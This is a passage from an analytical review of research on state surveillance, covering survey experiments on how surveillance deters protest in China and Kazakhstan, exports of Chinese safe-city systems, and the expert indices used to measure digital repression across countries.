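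The same worker may also threaten people. Guo describes agents who reassure some discontented residents and sternly warn others about the consequences of not complying. The protest count falls either way, but only the warnings are repression. Distinguishing the effects of reassurance and warnings would require the workers' logs, which record whom they visited and how each complaint ended. The phones and platforms that Zhang describes presumably produce many such logs, but for the workers' superiors.

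## How citizens respond to being watched

Grid workers' logs would record whom they had warned, but not whether the warning, or a camera outside the door, changed what people were willing to do. Researchers can study this with experiments that randomly assign some people to read about surveillance and then compare their answers with those of the others. Because the researcher assigns the surveillance, unrest cannot have caused it. However, the surveillance in these experiments is usually a paragraph of text, and the outcome is an answer on a questionnaire.

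### Informers and servers

*The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* reports a March 2019 experiment in which Xu compared digital surveillance with human informers. The participants were 539 students at two universities, one in northern and one in western China. Interviewers handed out paper questionnaires in dining halls and on campus roads because an online form might have made students wary. The students imagined that their university was moving them from a new hall of residence to an old, run-down one at the same price. In this scenario, they could complain through the Ministry of Education's online mailbox, and a complaint was more likely to succeed if many students joined in. If the university found out who had complained, it might interrogate them or record a demerit.

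One group then read that the university had promised benefits to some students in the hall to secretly report complainers. Another read that the university could identify complainers by monitoring online activity through its servers. A control group read that the university would not know who took part. The main results come from 353 students who answered the same questions before and after reading their text.

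| Outcome | Sample average | Effect of informers | Effect of online monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in students in the same hall (0–10) | 6.1 | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| Approval of the university (0–10) | 5.2 | −1.4 | −0.3 (not significant) |
| Willingness to complain (1–4) | 2.3 | −0.12 (not significant) | −0.28 |
| Share of the hall expected to complain | 44% | −18 points | −16 points |

Xu concludes that digital surveillance deters people about as well as informers do while causing less resentment, which may help explain why it has spread so fast. The trust result partly follows from the wording. Students rated the trustworthiness of their hall just after reading that some of its residents were informers, which gave them good reason to lower the rating. The approval result is better evidence, since the university does the spying in both scenarios. However, Xu measures regime legitimacy by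 approval of a university's rules. Xu replies that Chinese universities are state bodies that have helped to suppress student activists, but students may still judge their university and the Communist Party differently.

The evidence that informers deter people is weaker than the evidence for online monitoring. The effect of informers on willingness to complain becomes significant only when standard errors are clustered by university, and the data cover only two universities, too few for that method. The type of protest also matters, because students can hide an online complaint from a roommate but not from online monitoring. Neither type of surveillance made students significantly less willing to criticise the university in front of other students.

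The most useful result for understanding protest is that surveillance lowered the number of others students expected to join. Xu used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, and found that expectations about others accounted for much of the deterrence, while trust accounted for almost none. But Xu randomised the surveillance and not the expectations, so the analysis may overstate how much expectations matter. Timid students, for example, may expect few others to complain and also be unwilling to complain themselves.

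### The weeks after the Tianjin explosions

Xu also looked for an effect outside the experiment. On 12 August 2015, explosions at a warehouse in the port of Tianjin killed 173 people, and censorship on the social media platform Weibo rose tenfold. A national survey, the Chinese General Social Survey, was under way, so Xu compared internet users interviewed in the two weeks before the explosions with those interviewed in the two weeks after. Agreement that the law protects the right to criticise the government fell by 0.7 points on a five-point scale, and agreement that petitions go through unobstructed fell by about the same amount. Trust in other people did not change significantly.

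These changes are hard to attribute to surveillance. Approval of government reforms also fell by 0.7 points, and Xu blames the disaster itself for that drop. The disaster could equally have reduced people's faith in petitions. Xu responds that confidence fell further in provinces where more counties had piloted police cameras. But that difference is significant only for petitions, and street cameras are an indirect measure of how closely the state watches the internet. The free speech result also depends on the period. When Xu compares only the week before with the week after, the estimate is positive but not significant.

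### Support falls when people learn how the state uses surveillance

Students in the campus experiment read about surveillance that was plainly meant to catch them. Chinese officials more often present surveillance as protection against crime, and surveys find wide support for it. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, tested how much of this support remains when people receive other information. In spring 2023, they ran the same online experiment on two separate panels totaling 2,133 mostly young internet users.

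All participants read that cameras, facial recognition and the pandemic health codes help to catch criminals and contain infection. A control group read nothing more. The others also read that the state uses these tools to collect and analyse citizens' daily activities, or that it has used them against people it sees as threats, or both. The passage on repression drew on real cases in which officials used health codes to stop people from withdrawing their savings and cameras to monitor homeowners who were collectively defending their rights.

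| Tool | Average support (1–4) | Fall after reading both passages | Fall as a share of average support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras in public places | 3.35 | 0.13 | 4.0% |
| Cameras in residential areas | 3.30 | 0.18 | 5.4% |
| Phone location tracking | 2.7 | 0.32 | 11.6% |
| Analysis of phone use | 2.2 | 0.28 | 12.6% |

Even people who had read both passages still supported public cameras on average, with a mean answer between "support" and "strongly support". Reading about repression lowered support for the cameras about twice as much as reading about monitoring did. People objected mostly to analysis of their phone use, which covers messages, searches and purchases. Support for it averaged below the midpoint of 2.5 across all the groups.

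These figures leave out 481 people who skipped background questions, which included questions about political trust. With everyone included and no controls, the falls are somewhat smaller, between 0.12 and 0.27 points, but the pattern is the same. Chen and Zhan describe a "resistance threshold" between cameras and phones, but they measured support, not resistance. They did not ask about facial recognition as a separate tool, so the results show how people judge digital surveillance, not AI surveillance in particular.

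In *Knowing Is Disturbing*, Danqi Guo (not the Zhaowen Guo who interviewed neighbourhood patrols) and Kostka tested how learning about digital surveillance and censorship affects people's emotions. In mid-2023, 4,507 people in China read a story about a fictional character, Xiao Zhang. The story mentioned surveillance, censorship, both or neither, and the control applied either to Xiao Zhang in particular or to everyone equally. Respondents then rated how they would feel in Xiao Zhang's place. Learning about control raised negative emotions, such as fear and anger, only slightly, but had a much larger effect on positive ones, such as feeling secure. Surveillance disturbed people more than censorship did, and both disturbed them more when aimed at one person.

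Fear rose less than we would expect if surveillance mainly frightened people. People may find surveillance comforting until they learn that it is also used against the government's opponents. If so, a government would have a reason to keep that use secret, although secrecy would also prevent it from deterring opponents.

### Compliance that wears off

People in these experiments answered within minutes of reading about surveillance. Chen and Zhan examined a longer period in a study published in *Political Psychology* in August 2026. Two pilot surveillance projects in China happened to coincide with two national social surveys, which let them estimate how surveillance affects everyday compliance with the regime. Compliance rose significantly when the surveillance was new and then fell back, and reinforcing the surveillance did not sustain the rise. Chen and Zhan attribute this partly to people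 reassessing the risk of breaking the rules.

A launch campaign could explain why compliance rose and then faded, if officials put up posters and sent out extra patrols in the first months. Governments may also have chosen orderly places for their pilots, but this would not explain the change in compliance, because such places would probably have stayed orderly.

If the finding holds, the survey experiments may measure the effect of surveillance when it is strongest, because participants have just received the information. But arrests could renew the threat, and neither kind of study tests how people react when someone they know goes to prison.

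### Cameras that cut crime

People may also protest less because their lives have improved. Ma and colleagues estimate the effect of cameras on crime in Chinese cities between 2014 and 2019. Cities with rising crime may buy more cameras, so the researchers use the earlier presence of local camera manufacturers as an instrumental variable. A city that already had camera makers would tend to install more cameras regardless of changes in its crime rate.

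Crime fell faster in cities with denser camera networks, especially crime that is visible in public. The instrument would mislead if cities with camera makers also had booming electronics industries, since new jobs could reduce crime too. The larger fall in visible crime makes this explanation somewhat less likely, because jobs should also reduce crime that a street camera cannot see. In *The Deterrent Effect of Surveillance Cameras on Crime*, Gómez, Mejía and Tobón studied cameras that Medellín, Colombia, had allocated almost at random, and also found fewer crimes, along with fewer arrests. The police had not increased their monitoring capacity and could not use the footage in prosecutions, so the cameras must have worked by deterring offenders.

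Ma and colleagues also associate more surveillance with higher satisfaction with the government, a greater sense of security and longer working hours. In the 2024 working paper, the increase in hours was larger for women. The finding on hours is informative because someone afraid to criticise the government might well claim to be satisfied with it but has little reason to exaggerate their working hours.

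In *The heterogeneous impact of public security cameras on safety perceptions in cities*, Liang, Liu and colleagues matched 22,572 police contracts for surveillance equipment to a household survey of about 11,400 urban residents in 2016 and 2018. Where police had spent more per head, local residents rated their community as safer, but migrants did so only if they had close ties to people nearby. The effect appeared only in cities where people trusted the local authorities.

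The effect on local residents is tiny. The abstract gives a gain of 0.2 points on a 1-to-4 scale for 10% more spending, but the estimated coefficient of 0.020 per unit of log spending implies a gain of 0.002 points. Even ten times the spending would add less than 0.05 points. The gap between locals and migrants is significant only at the 10% level. Liang and colleagues use past protests as an instrument for camera spending, which is hard to defend because protests and the disputes behind them can affect how safe people feel even without cameras.

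### Contentment or fear

Cameras could therefore reduce protest by making streets safer and residents happier with their officials. Researchers who find fewer protests after a camera purchase need to rule this out before they attribute the drop to repression.

Several findings suggest that contentment does not fully explain the fall in protest. Beraja and colleagues found that cameras without facial recognition made no detectable difference to how unrest responds to the weather, although cameras alone should reduce protest if safer streets were the reason for the fall. The street-view study found signs that protests moved a block or so away from cameras, and contented people would have no reason to move them. Migrants, who include many of the workers with claims for unpaid wages, did not feel safer. These findings are not conclusive, because facial recognition may cut crime more than cameras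 alone do, and protests by local residents could fall while protests by migrants continue.

Surveys of satisfaction cannot settle the matter, because surveillance may make people careful about what they tell an interviewer.

### Does fear spoil the state's data?

Governments face the same difficulty. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* argues that surveillance software reveals less about people the more they fear it. The argument draws on the economist Timur Kuran's idea of preference falsification, which means expressing views in public that one does not hold in private. In this account, people avoid the words, routes and contacts that the software treats as signs of disloyalty, so it misses real opponents and flags innocent people, and the ruler mistakes obedience for support.

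The best test of the first step is an online experiment that Karpa (2026) ran in Kazakhstan in November 2023, reported in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*. Of the 5,025 participants, one group read a reminder that the government can access information about online activity, another read an assurance that encryption protected their answers, and a third read neither. Participants then answered three sensitive questions, such as whether it is justified to take part in protests for political change, and a harmless one about working more than 50 hours a week. They could choose "prefer not to answer" for any question.

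The reminder raised refusals on the sensitive questions by 3.3 percentage points, mostly on the protest question, and had no effect on the harmless question. Refusals rose by 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and by 0.9 points among everyone else. Fear therefore keeps some people from answering, mainly those whose views a government would particularly want to know.

The distortion is small, however. Without the reminder, 45% of those who answered the protest question said protest was justified, and with it 44% did. The share who considered Russia's invasion of Ukraine justified rose from 37% to 40%, although the reminder is unlikely to have changed anyone's opinion of the war. A government using these results would get fewer answers but would misjudge the balance of opinion only slightly.

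The experiment measures only the fear the reminder adds, and around 30% of respondents refused to answer the sensitive questions even without it. Some of them may have had no opinion, while others may already have been afraid. The assurance of privacy did not get them to answer, but they might not have believed it. Karpa paid respondents through their phone numbers, and people in Kazakhstan must register SIM cards with an ID. The total distortion could therefore be much larger than the experiment shows.

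The argument also assumes that the state depends on what people say. In 2022 Chen and Zhan interviewed police officers in a southern Chinese city, who preferred phone location data to other surveillance tools because it was convenient and accurate. This data does not depend on the phone owner's honesty. People can leave their phones at home, but it is hard to do so every day. Fear should therefore distort location tracking and face matching less than it distorts predictions of loyalty.

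Even if nobody hid anything, software that searches a whole population for opponents would produce mostly false alarms because opponents are rare, as *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* points out. In a population of one million with 100 real opponents, a system that is right 99% of the time about everyone would flag 99 opponents and 9,999 innocent people. If half the opponents learned to avoid detection, it would flag about 50 opponents and the same 9,999 innocent people. Hiding makes the results worse, but the main problem is that opponents are rare. Police can reduce this problem by searching only among people they already suspect, and the essay accepts that AI works well for that.

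The essay's main case is China's health codes, which restricted so many people with so little explanation that they contributed to the protests of November 2022. This shows that automated control can provoke a backlash, but not that fear had made the data unreliable. In Henan province, officials reportedly turned codes red to stop bank depositors from travelling to protest, so the damage to trust came from officials misusing the system.

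Nobody seems to have tested the central claim by comparing how accurately a state's software identifies opponents before and after people learn to hide from it. Even if its accuracy did fall, the ruler could still gain, because opponents who stay silent to hide from the state also hide from one another. In the student experiment, surveillance made people expect fewer others to join them.

### From a survey answer to a protest

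Because researchers assign the scenarios at random, they can be fairly confident that the scenarios caused the differences in answers. But people may report less willingness to protest because they are less willing or because they are less candid, and the refusals in Karpa's study are evidence that surveillance reduces candour. Xu's anonymous paper forms make this less of a problem than it would be online. Guo and Kostka found that learning about digital control changed attitudes much more when they asked about Xiao Zhang's situation than when they asked about the government's real policies. Respondents may have hidden their views of the real government or talked themselves into accepting what they cannot change. Either way, answers about a fictional situation are a poor guide to how people will treat the real government.

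Saying in a survey that you would complain is also easier than complaining. Suppose that 40 of 100 students say they would complain, but only 5 actually would. After reading about surveillance, 30 say they would. Real complaints could stay at 5, if the ten who changed their minds would never have acted anyway, or fall to zero, if the five were among them. The survey would show the same drop of ten in both cases. An average is a particularly poor guide to the behaviour of the few organisers whom police most want to stop.

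Xu argues that students are the group most likely to protest, so surveillance that deters them should deter other people even more. But it could also deter other people less, because those who never intended to protest can't be deterred. The experiment is better evidence about how deterrence works than about how many protests it prevents. If people stay at home because they expect others to, surveillance should reduce mass gatherings more than petitions by individuals, and researchers could test this with records of protest size.

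## Which governments import surveillance systems

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from China, but Chinese firms now sell similar systems abroad. People who fear that AI surveillance is making the world more autocratic are often thinking of these sales. Governments that are already tightening control may buy the most, so researchers need to know which governments buy and why before they can test whether an imported system changes a country's politics.

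### What a safe-city package contains

Many of these sales are "safe city" packages of cameras, networks and police command centres. Greitens describes the core of a safe city as a software platform that combines camera footage, criminal records and other government databases for officers in the command centre. The platform can also take in results from facial and number-plate recognition. One company often supplies the platform, while others, sometimes Western, supply the rest.

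In November 2018, for example, the Philippine government agreed on a 12,000-camera system with Huawei and a Chinese construction company. It was meant to cut crime by 15% and improve response times by 25%. The system was to cost 20.3 billion pesos (close to $400 million), and a loan from China Eximbank, a state bank, was to cover 19.1 billion of that.

The "safe city" label also covers much smaller purchases. According to *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, Carter and Carter's (2025) study of Huawei's projects abroad, Uganda received a "Safe City" platform in 2015 with 20 cameras at 10 points in its capital. In 2019 its security forces ordered a $126 million facial recognition system from Huawei. A study that records only whether a country has a safe city would treat Uganda the same in both years.

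### How far the systems have spread

In 2019 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found 73 agreements in 52 countries for its brief *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"*. CSIS looked only at Huawei's products, but it included memoranda of understanding and deals for ordinary cameras without AI.

In the same year, Feldstein, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, published an index of AI surveillance from suppliers of any nationality. It covered facial recognition, smart or safe cities, data-driven policing and automated monitoring of social media. Feldstein found at least one of these in 75 of 176 countries. *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (2022) updated the number to 97. Some of the increase may come from the updated dataset also covering "big data" surveillance.

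Huawei's own figure for 2018 was over 700 cities in more than 100 countries and regions. Greitens, who counted at least 80 countries with Chinese platforms, notes that Huawei has reason to exaggerate and suspects the true number is between its figure and the researchers' lower ones.

Democracies are at least as likely as autocracies to use AI surveillance, according to Feldstein's index. The 2019 figures, as cited in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021), show it in use in 51% of advanced democracies, 37% of closed autocracies and 41% of the regimes in between. In 2022, 52 of the 97 countries using it were democracies. But the index includes only publicly documented systems, and closed states probably disclose less.

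The newest count, published in March 2026 by the Institute of Development Studies (IDS), a British research institute, covers fewer countries in more detail. It reports on Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. These 11 countries have spent more than $2 billion on surveillance systems, and Nigeria alone has spent more than $470 million, according to Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026). Chinese companies supplied all 11 countries, Nyabiage reported in the *South China Morning Post*. A typical purchase includes 2,000 to 5,000 smart cameras and software that can check faces against identity registers, driving licences and telephone records, according to ADF Magazine.

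All 11 governments in the IDS report bought such systems, so the report can't show how buyers differ from other countries. A researcher who compares countries with and without Chinese systems may be comparing two groups that both have surveillance, since governments can buy it from companies elsewhere. An earlier IDS study, *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens* (2023), found that Ghana, Malawi, Morocco, Nigeria and Zambia also bought from American, British, EU and Israeli companies.

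### A database of 1,636 deals

Beraja, Kao and colleagues, the economists who studied Chinese prefectures, have also made the most systematic attempt to find out who buys surveillance AI. For *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), a revision of a 2023 paper, they started with the 1,300 sources that Feldstein cited in 2019. They used software to extract the exporter, importer, year and company from each source, and a research assistant checked the results. Only 313 of the sources described a deal. The researchers then searched 15,351 company and news pages about the firms in Feldstein's report, and looked for exports by 2,878 surveillance AI companies in a financial database.

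One study found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, in which 36 countries exported surveillance systems to 136 countries. China had 250 deals and the United States had 215. Most of the study's analysis covers only the 100 largest economies.

The database depends on what companies and journalists publicise. It includes sales to private firms, on the grounds that these often act as intermediaries for governments, so Beraja and colleagues repeat their tests on "smart city" deals alone. They know the price of only about 5% of deals and otherwise count small and large contracts equally. Their definition of surveillance AI also seems broader than facial recognition, since one deal in the database is for Israeli "digital intelligence" that helped Brazilian police seize drug smugglers' assets.

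To see whether China is unusual, Beraja and colleagues compare trade in surveillance AI with trade in 16 categories of goods from United Nations statistics. The categories are meant to capture frontier technologies such as robotics and genomics, but they also include steam turbines. For each pair of countries, they record whether one sold the other anything in a category.

China sold surveillance AI to 83 countries and the United States to 57. After controls for GDP and distance, China's advantage in AI over its other frontier exports is 47 percentage points larger than the average exporter's. This is the highest figure of any country, and the American one is more than 10 points lower. Demand from the Chinese police is a likely reason, since the earlier prefecture study found that firms with police contracts became more likely to export.

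### What "more likely to import" means

Beraja and colleagues report that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI. They put a country in this group if it scores below 7 on the Polity scale, a standard rating of regimes, and call the others mature democracies. The raw averages seem to contradict their finding:

| Average number of deals per importing country | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
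|---|---|---|
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies buy more than twice as much surveillance AI as autocracies and weak democracies, partly because they are richer. With GDP and distance held constant, an autocracy or weak democracy is 3.8 percentage points less likely than a mature democracy to buy a given category of frontier goods from a given exporter. For surveillance AI, the gap is about half a point. Less democratic countries therefore buy about as much surveillance AI as similar democracies, but less of other advanced technology.

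The result for purchases from China is stronger. Autocracies and weak democracies are about 22 points more likely than comparable mature democracies to buy Chinese surveillance AI, an estimate about twice its standard error. For American surveillance AI, the difference is close to zero. Beraja and colleagues also compare the two countries directly and find a gap of 32 points between China and the United States, with a standard error of 10, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

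China shows no such tilt in any of the other 16 categories. That comparison is limited because China probably sells some of those goods to almost every country, so a yes-or-no measure of trade can't show a tilt in them. But the result for AI also holds for the amount of trade.

American companies may refuse to sell to autocracies, or not disclose the sales when they do. Three of the 23 American firms in the data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) have published bans, the first in 2018. American exports before 2018 were skewed even more towards mature democracies, so the bans cannot explain the difference. The estimate for China in that period is smaller, 17 points, and significant only at the 10% level. It also matches the estimate that uses only Feldstein's sources to three decimal places, so one set of figures may have been printed twice.

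### Purchases in years of unrest

Beraja and colleagues also follow each autocracy and weak democracy over time, as they did with Chinese prefectures. When unrest is one standard deviation higher, a country is 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI that year. Imports were not unusually high two years before the unrest, and they did not stay high afterwards. In mature democracies, imports fell slightly in years of unrest, but not significantly. The two groups contain different countries, so their estimates are roughly independent, and the difference between them is more than twice its standard error.

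The evidence that imports rise after unrest only for Chinese AI is much weaker. The estimates for other frontier goods from China are 2 to 6 points, with standard errors of 6 or 7, so a rise as large as the one for AI is possible. The estimates for American surveillance AI are larger than those for Chinese AI but very imprecise.

Unlike the quarterly prefecture data, the international data are annual, so a contract signed in January and a protest in November are recorded under the same year. The definition of unrest is also much broader, covering 12 types of event, including coercion and assault, compared with three in the prefecture study. Two of Beraja and colleagues' sample headlines for "unrest" report arrests, one of activists in Laos and the other of Tibetan monks. Some of the association may therefore arise because governments buy surveillance in years when they are already cracking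 down.

### Why declining elections may not be an effect

The finding most directly related to autocratization concerns elections. Beraja and colleagues built an index from 27 questions about each country's elections, such as whether the government harassed the opposition or kept out monitors. They compared the change in the index between 2005–07 and 2018–20 with how much Chinese surveillance AI each country imported in years of high unrest.

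Across 46 autocracies and weak democracies, one standard deviation more of these imports is associated with a 0.56-point decline in the index relative to other countries. The average mature democracy scores about 0.7 points higher than the average autocracy or weak democracy, so it would be very surprising if cameras and software alone had an effect that large.

Beraja and colleagues suggest that imports and democratic decline may be "joint outcomes of regimes' move towards greater political control", and they do not claim that the imports cause the decline. Suppose that two presidents each nearly lose an election. One accepts the warning, while the other bans the main rival, closes a newspaper and buys 2,000 cameras. Ten years later the second country has worse elections and more cameras, but the ban and the closure would have made its elections worse even without the cameras.

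Other results in the study fit this explanation, since a ruler who wants more control would buy both weapons and surveillance from any country willing to sell. Autocracies and weak democracies that imported American surveillance AI during unrest declined by a similar amount, 0.67 points, although this estimate is less certain. Imports of Chinese weapons also rise with unrest, while Chinese investment in infrastructure does not.

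The design also can't establish whether the imports came before or after the change in the index. It measures the index only at the beginning and end of a period of more than ten years and adds up the imports in between. A country that rigged its elections in 2009 and bought cameras in 2017 looks the same as one that did these things in the opposite order.

Part of the association may result from how the index and imports are measured. The index falls when riots, protests or deadly violence accompany an election, and the import measure counts only purchases in years of high unrest. A country with violent elections is therefore more likely both to score low on the index and to have its purchases counted. Beraja and colleagues control for total unrest, which should remove some of this overlap.

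The association is also fragile. For smart-city deals alone, where governments are the explicit buyers, the estimate shrinks to −0.21, with a standard error of 0.24. The index's fair-elections component shows no clear relationship with imports.

In the same study, 1 of the 21 countries that imported more than the median during high unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 that imported less. If imports made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance nearly one time in five. A country heading for democracy may also be less interested in buying surveillance systems.

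### Income, population and Chinese aid

Two other sources suggest that regime type matters less. CSIS found that 71% of Huawei's safe-city agreements were in countries rated "partly free" or "not free" by Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom. The same share was in middle-income countries, and CSIS concluded that income predicts adoption about as well as freedom does. These figures are shares of agreements, not regression estimates, so they would have to be compared with each group's share of all countries to show whether it is overrepresented. They also cannot separate the effects of income and freedom, because many middle-income countries are only partly free.

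Carter and Carter use a regression to analyse 153 Huawei projects, worth about $1.6 billion, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. The projects come from a database of Chinese development finance. Democracies received 55% of the total value, largely because Indonesia received $391 million. Without Indonesia, nearly 70% went to autocracies.

One regression tests which country characteristics predict the value of Huawei's commitments in a given year. Larger populations, lower GDP per head and more Chinese aid predict more Huawei transfers. Regime type does not predict transfers once the regression controls for the other characteristics, and neither do natural resources or coup attempts in the previous year.

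Controlling for aid could hide a role for regime type if autocracies receive more Huawei projects because Beijing first gives them more aid. But this is unlikely to be the main reason for the disagreement with the trade study, because Beraja and colleagues also controlled for Chinese aid and their estimate hardly changed.

The more likely reason is that the two studies cover different products. About 90% of the value of Huawei's projects is in communications, which includes surveillance equipment but also ordinary telephone and internet networks. Any poor country with a large population needs those networks, whatever its politics. Carter and Carter contrast Huawei transfers with facial recognition, which goes disproportionately to non-democracies with histories of unrest.

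An invented example shows how both findings can be true. A Chinese company deals with 10 autocracies and 10 democracies of similar size and wealth. A telephone network costs $20 million and a facial recognition system $2 million.

| | 10 autocracies | 10 democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers of telephone networks | 6 | 6 |
| Buyers of facial recognition | 5 | 2 |
| Total spending | $130 million | $124 million |

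Autocracies are two and a half times as likely as democracies to buy facial recognition, but they spend only 5% more in total. A regression of total spending on regime type would probably show no difference.

Safe cities fall between these two products, since they can include facial recognition but also ordinary cameras and emergency call centres. Greitens found little correlation between a country's level of democracy and its adoption of Chinese policing platforms. In the trade study, however, smart-city deals tilt towards less democratic countries as much as surveillance AI deals do overall. The two studies define both the product and the regimes differently. Beraja and colleagues group weak democracies with autocracies, so their result does not show that dictatorships in particular favour Chinese systems.

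### Demand or supply?

Explanations for the spread of these systems tend to emphasize either demand from buyers or China's role. Among buyers' reasons, DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023) points to price, availability and local security threats. Huawei's telecommunications equipment can be 30% cheaper than its competitors', according to Carter and Carter. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that demand depends more on local politics than on Chinese grand strategy. The link between unrest and imports also supports the demand explanation, because China doesn't control when protests break out in other countries.

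Many buyers say they want to reduce crime, and Greitens finds that countries with high crime rates are more likely to adopt Chinese platforms, which supports this explanation. It is less clear whether the systems reduce crime. Huawei claimed that crime fell by 46% in 2015 in the Kenyan regions its system covered, but CSIS notes that Kenya's police reported a smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa.

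Supply-led accounts emphasise China's loans, subsidies and diplomacy. Atlantic Council's *China's Surveillance Ecosystem* (2022) accepts that governments buy for local reasons but argues that Beijing's promotion shapes what they adopt. The Philippine project, with a Chinese loan for 94% of its cost, illustrates both local demand and Chinese promotion. Greitens's testimony to a US congressional commission, *China, Regime Security, & Authoritarian Collaboration* (2025), reports a working paper with Edward Goldring, which found that the strongest predictor of receiving Chinese surveillance technology is whether a country has a strategic partnership with China, and at what level.

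Both governments must agree to a partnership, however, so this result doesn't show which side drives the sales. A ruler who fears an uprising may seek a partnership to get police equipment, and China may offer one in exchange for access to a port. Greitens distinguishes authoritarian governments that want to stay in power from governments that want less violent crime. The same system could have quite different effects on repression under these two kinds of government.

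Causal research has to consider why governments buy surveillance systems. If they buy because of unrest or a planned crackdown, repression would probably have risen anyway, as in Easton. If they buy because Chinese credit happened to become available, the purchase is closer to an experiment. Carter and Carter record such a case in 2014 and 2015, when China extended its Belt and Road infrastructure programme in sub-Saharan Africa. The expansion accounted for 36% of the region's Huawei transfers over the whole period. But using it as an instrumental variable would probably violate the exclusion restriction, because Chinese roads, loans and diplomatic support can also strengthen a ruler.

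## How digital repression is measured across countries

To test whether a Chinese loan or a safe-city contract changed how a government treats its opponents, researchers need comparable figures on repression for many countries. Xu could count prisoners in China, and Beraja and colleagues could count reported unrest, but few countries have the records for the same counts. Cross-country studies therefore often use indices based on experts' judgements of digital repression, which covers surveillance, censorship, internet shutdowns and arrests for online speech.

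### Experts rate their own countries

The Digital Society Project surveys experts about politics on the internet. It works through the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), a network of thousands of scholars who rate political institutions around the world. *Digital Society Survey Codebook* (Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues, 2026) describes the experts on each country as scholars or professionals who know it well and are usually its citizens or residents. Five or more experts normally answer each question.

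In separate questions, experts rate how often the government shuts down domestic access to the Internet and how comprehensively it monitors political content on social media. Both questions use a scale from 0 to 4, on which higher scores mean more freedom.

| Score | Internet shutdowns | Monitoring of political content on social media |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A regular practice | Virtually all content |
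| 1 | Numerous times this year | Most content |
| 2 | Several times this year | Key political issues about half the time |
| 3 | On a few occasions | Only on a limited basis |
| 4 | Never or almost never | Not at all or almost not at all |

The monitoring scores are likely to contain more guesswork than the shutdown scores, because an expert can remember a national internet blackout but can hardly know how many posts the police read.

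Experts also judge how likely the police are to arrest a citizen who posts political content against the government, from "extremely likely" to "extremely unlikely". Arrest counts can miss this risk, because if fear stops everyone from posting, arrests fall to zero, but the likelihood of arrest for anyone who did post may still be high. In that case, though, experts have to judge how the police would respond to something nobody is doing.

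None of the survey's questions mentions cameras, facial recognition or AI.

### How a model combines the answers

V-Dem combines its experts' answers using an item response model, a statistical method that estimates a hidden quantity, such as how much a government monitors, from several imperfect ratings of it. It uses this model instead of a simple average because experts may understand the same words differently.

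If one expert rates a country's monitoring 2 and another rates it 3, they may disagree about what the government does, or they may agree but define "limited" differently. If the second expert consistently gives milder ratings than others who rate the same things, the model may treat that 3 as equivalent to everyone else's 2. It also gives less weight to experts whose ratings often conflict with the rest.

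The model produces a score for each country and year, usually between −5 and 5, with 0 close to the average. It also produces a range that has a 68% chance of containing the true score, if the model is right. Mechkova and colleagues advise users to consider this range, because scores can shift slightly between releases when experts join or leave. They strongly advise against using scores based on three or fewer experts, since one person's change of mind could look like a change in the country. *Digital Society Project Dataset v8* (Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues, 2026) contains the latest scores, which cover 179 countries from 2000 to 2025.

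### Freedom on the Net

Freedom House, the American organisation whose political ratings CSIS used in its study of safe cities, publishes a yearly index of internet freedom called Freedom on the Net. Each country gets a score from 0 (least free) to 100. Researchers use 21 questions to award up to 25 points for access to the internet, 35 for freedom of content and 40 for users' rights, according to the *Freedom on the Net Research Methodology*. A country with 70 points or more is "free", and one with fewer than 40 is "not free".

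State surveillance of online activity accounts for 6 of the 100 points. Researchers consider nine sub-questions when they award these points, and only one concerns AI, namely whether the state uses it for online surveillance without proper oversight. The question does not cover street cameras. Another 9 points depend on the quality and price of internet connections, so a country that laid new cables while increasing its monitoring could receive a higher score.

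Freedom House has also changed how it produces the scores. Outside researchers used to draft them for each country, then discuss them at regional meetings. According to Tech Policy Press's *Global internet freedom declines for 15th consecutive year*, Freedom House lost government funding and had to end its contracts with these researchers. For the 2025 edition, its own staff reviewed the scores and consulted independent experts on most of the countries.

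*Freedom on the Net 2026* (Vesteinsson, 2026), the latest edition, reports that internet freedom declined for the sixteenth year in a row. Between June 2025 and May 2026, conditions worsened in 16 countries and improved in 8, compared with 27 and 17 a year earlier (Freedom House, *Persistent Authoritarian Repression and Backsliding in Democracies*, 2025). The share of countries in decline rose from 38% to 42%, but this comparison is weak because the index shrank from 72 countries to 38, which Freedom House picked for variety. For the same reason, it is hard to compare with earlier years the finding that only 9.1% of internet users live in "free" countries, which is highlighted in *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026).

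Shutdowns and censorship account for most of the large changes in the index. Iran's score fell furthest, after a shutdown of about 88 days, and Bangladesh improved most, in its first year without a shutdown since 2016. Nigeria's score fell significantly because of months of local internet disruptions in Zamfara State. Nigeria is also a large buyer of surveillance systems, so a researcher who compared surveillance spending with changes in the index could easily attribute the fall to surveillance.

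### What governments can do and what they do

Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, built two indices from the Digital Society Project's scores. Their digital repression index combines six scores for how much governments filter websites, censor, monitor and shut down social media, shut down the internet, and steer people towards state-controlled platforms. Their digital capacity index combines four scores for governments' ability to filter websites, shut down the internet, regulate online content and defend against cyberattacks. Each score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before it enters an index.

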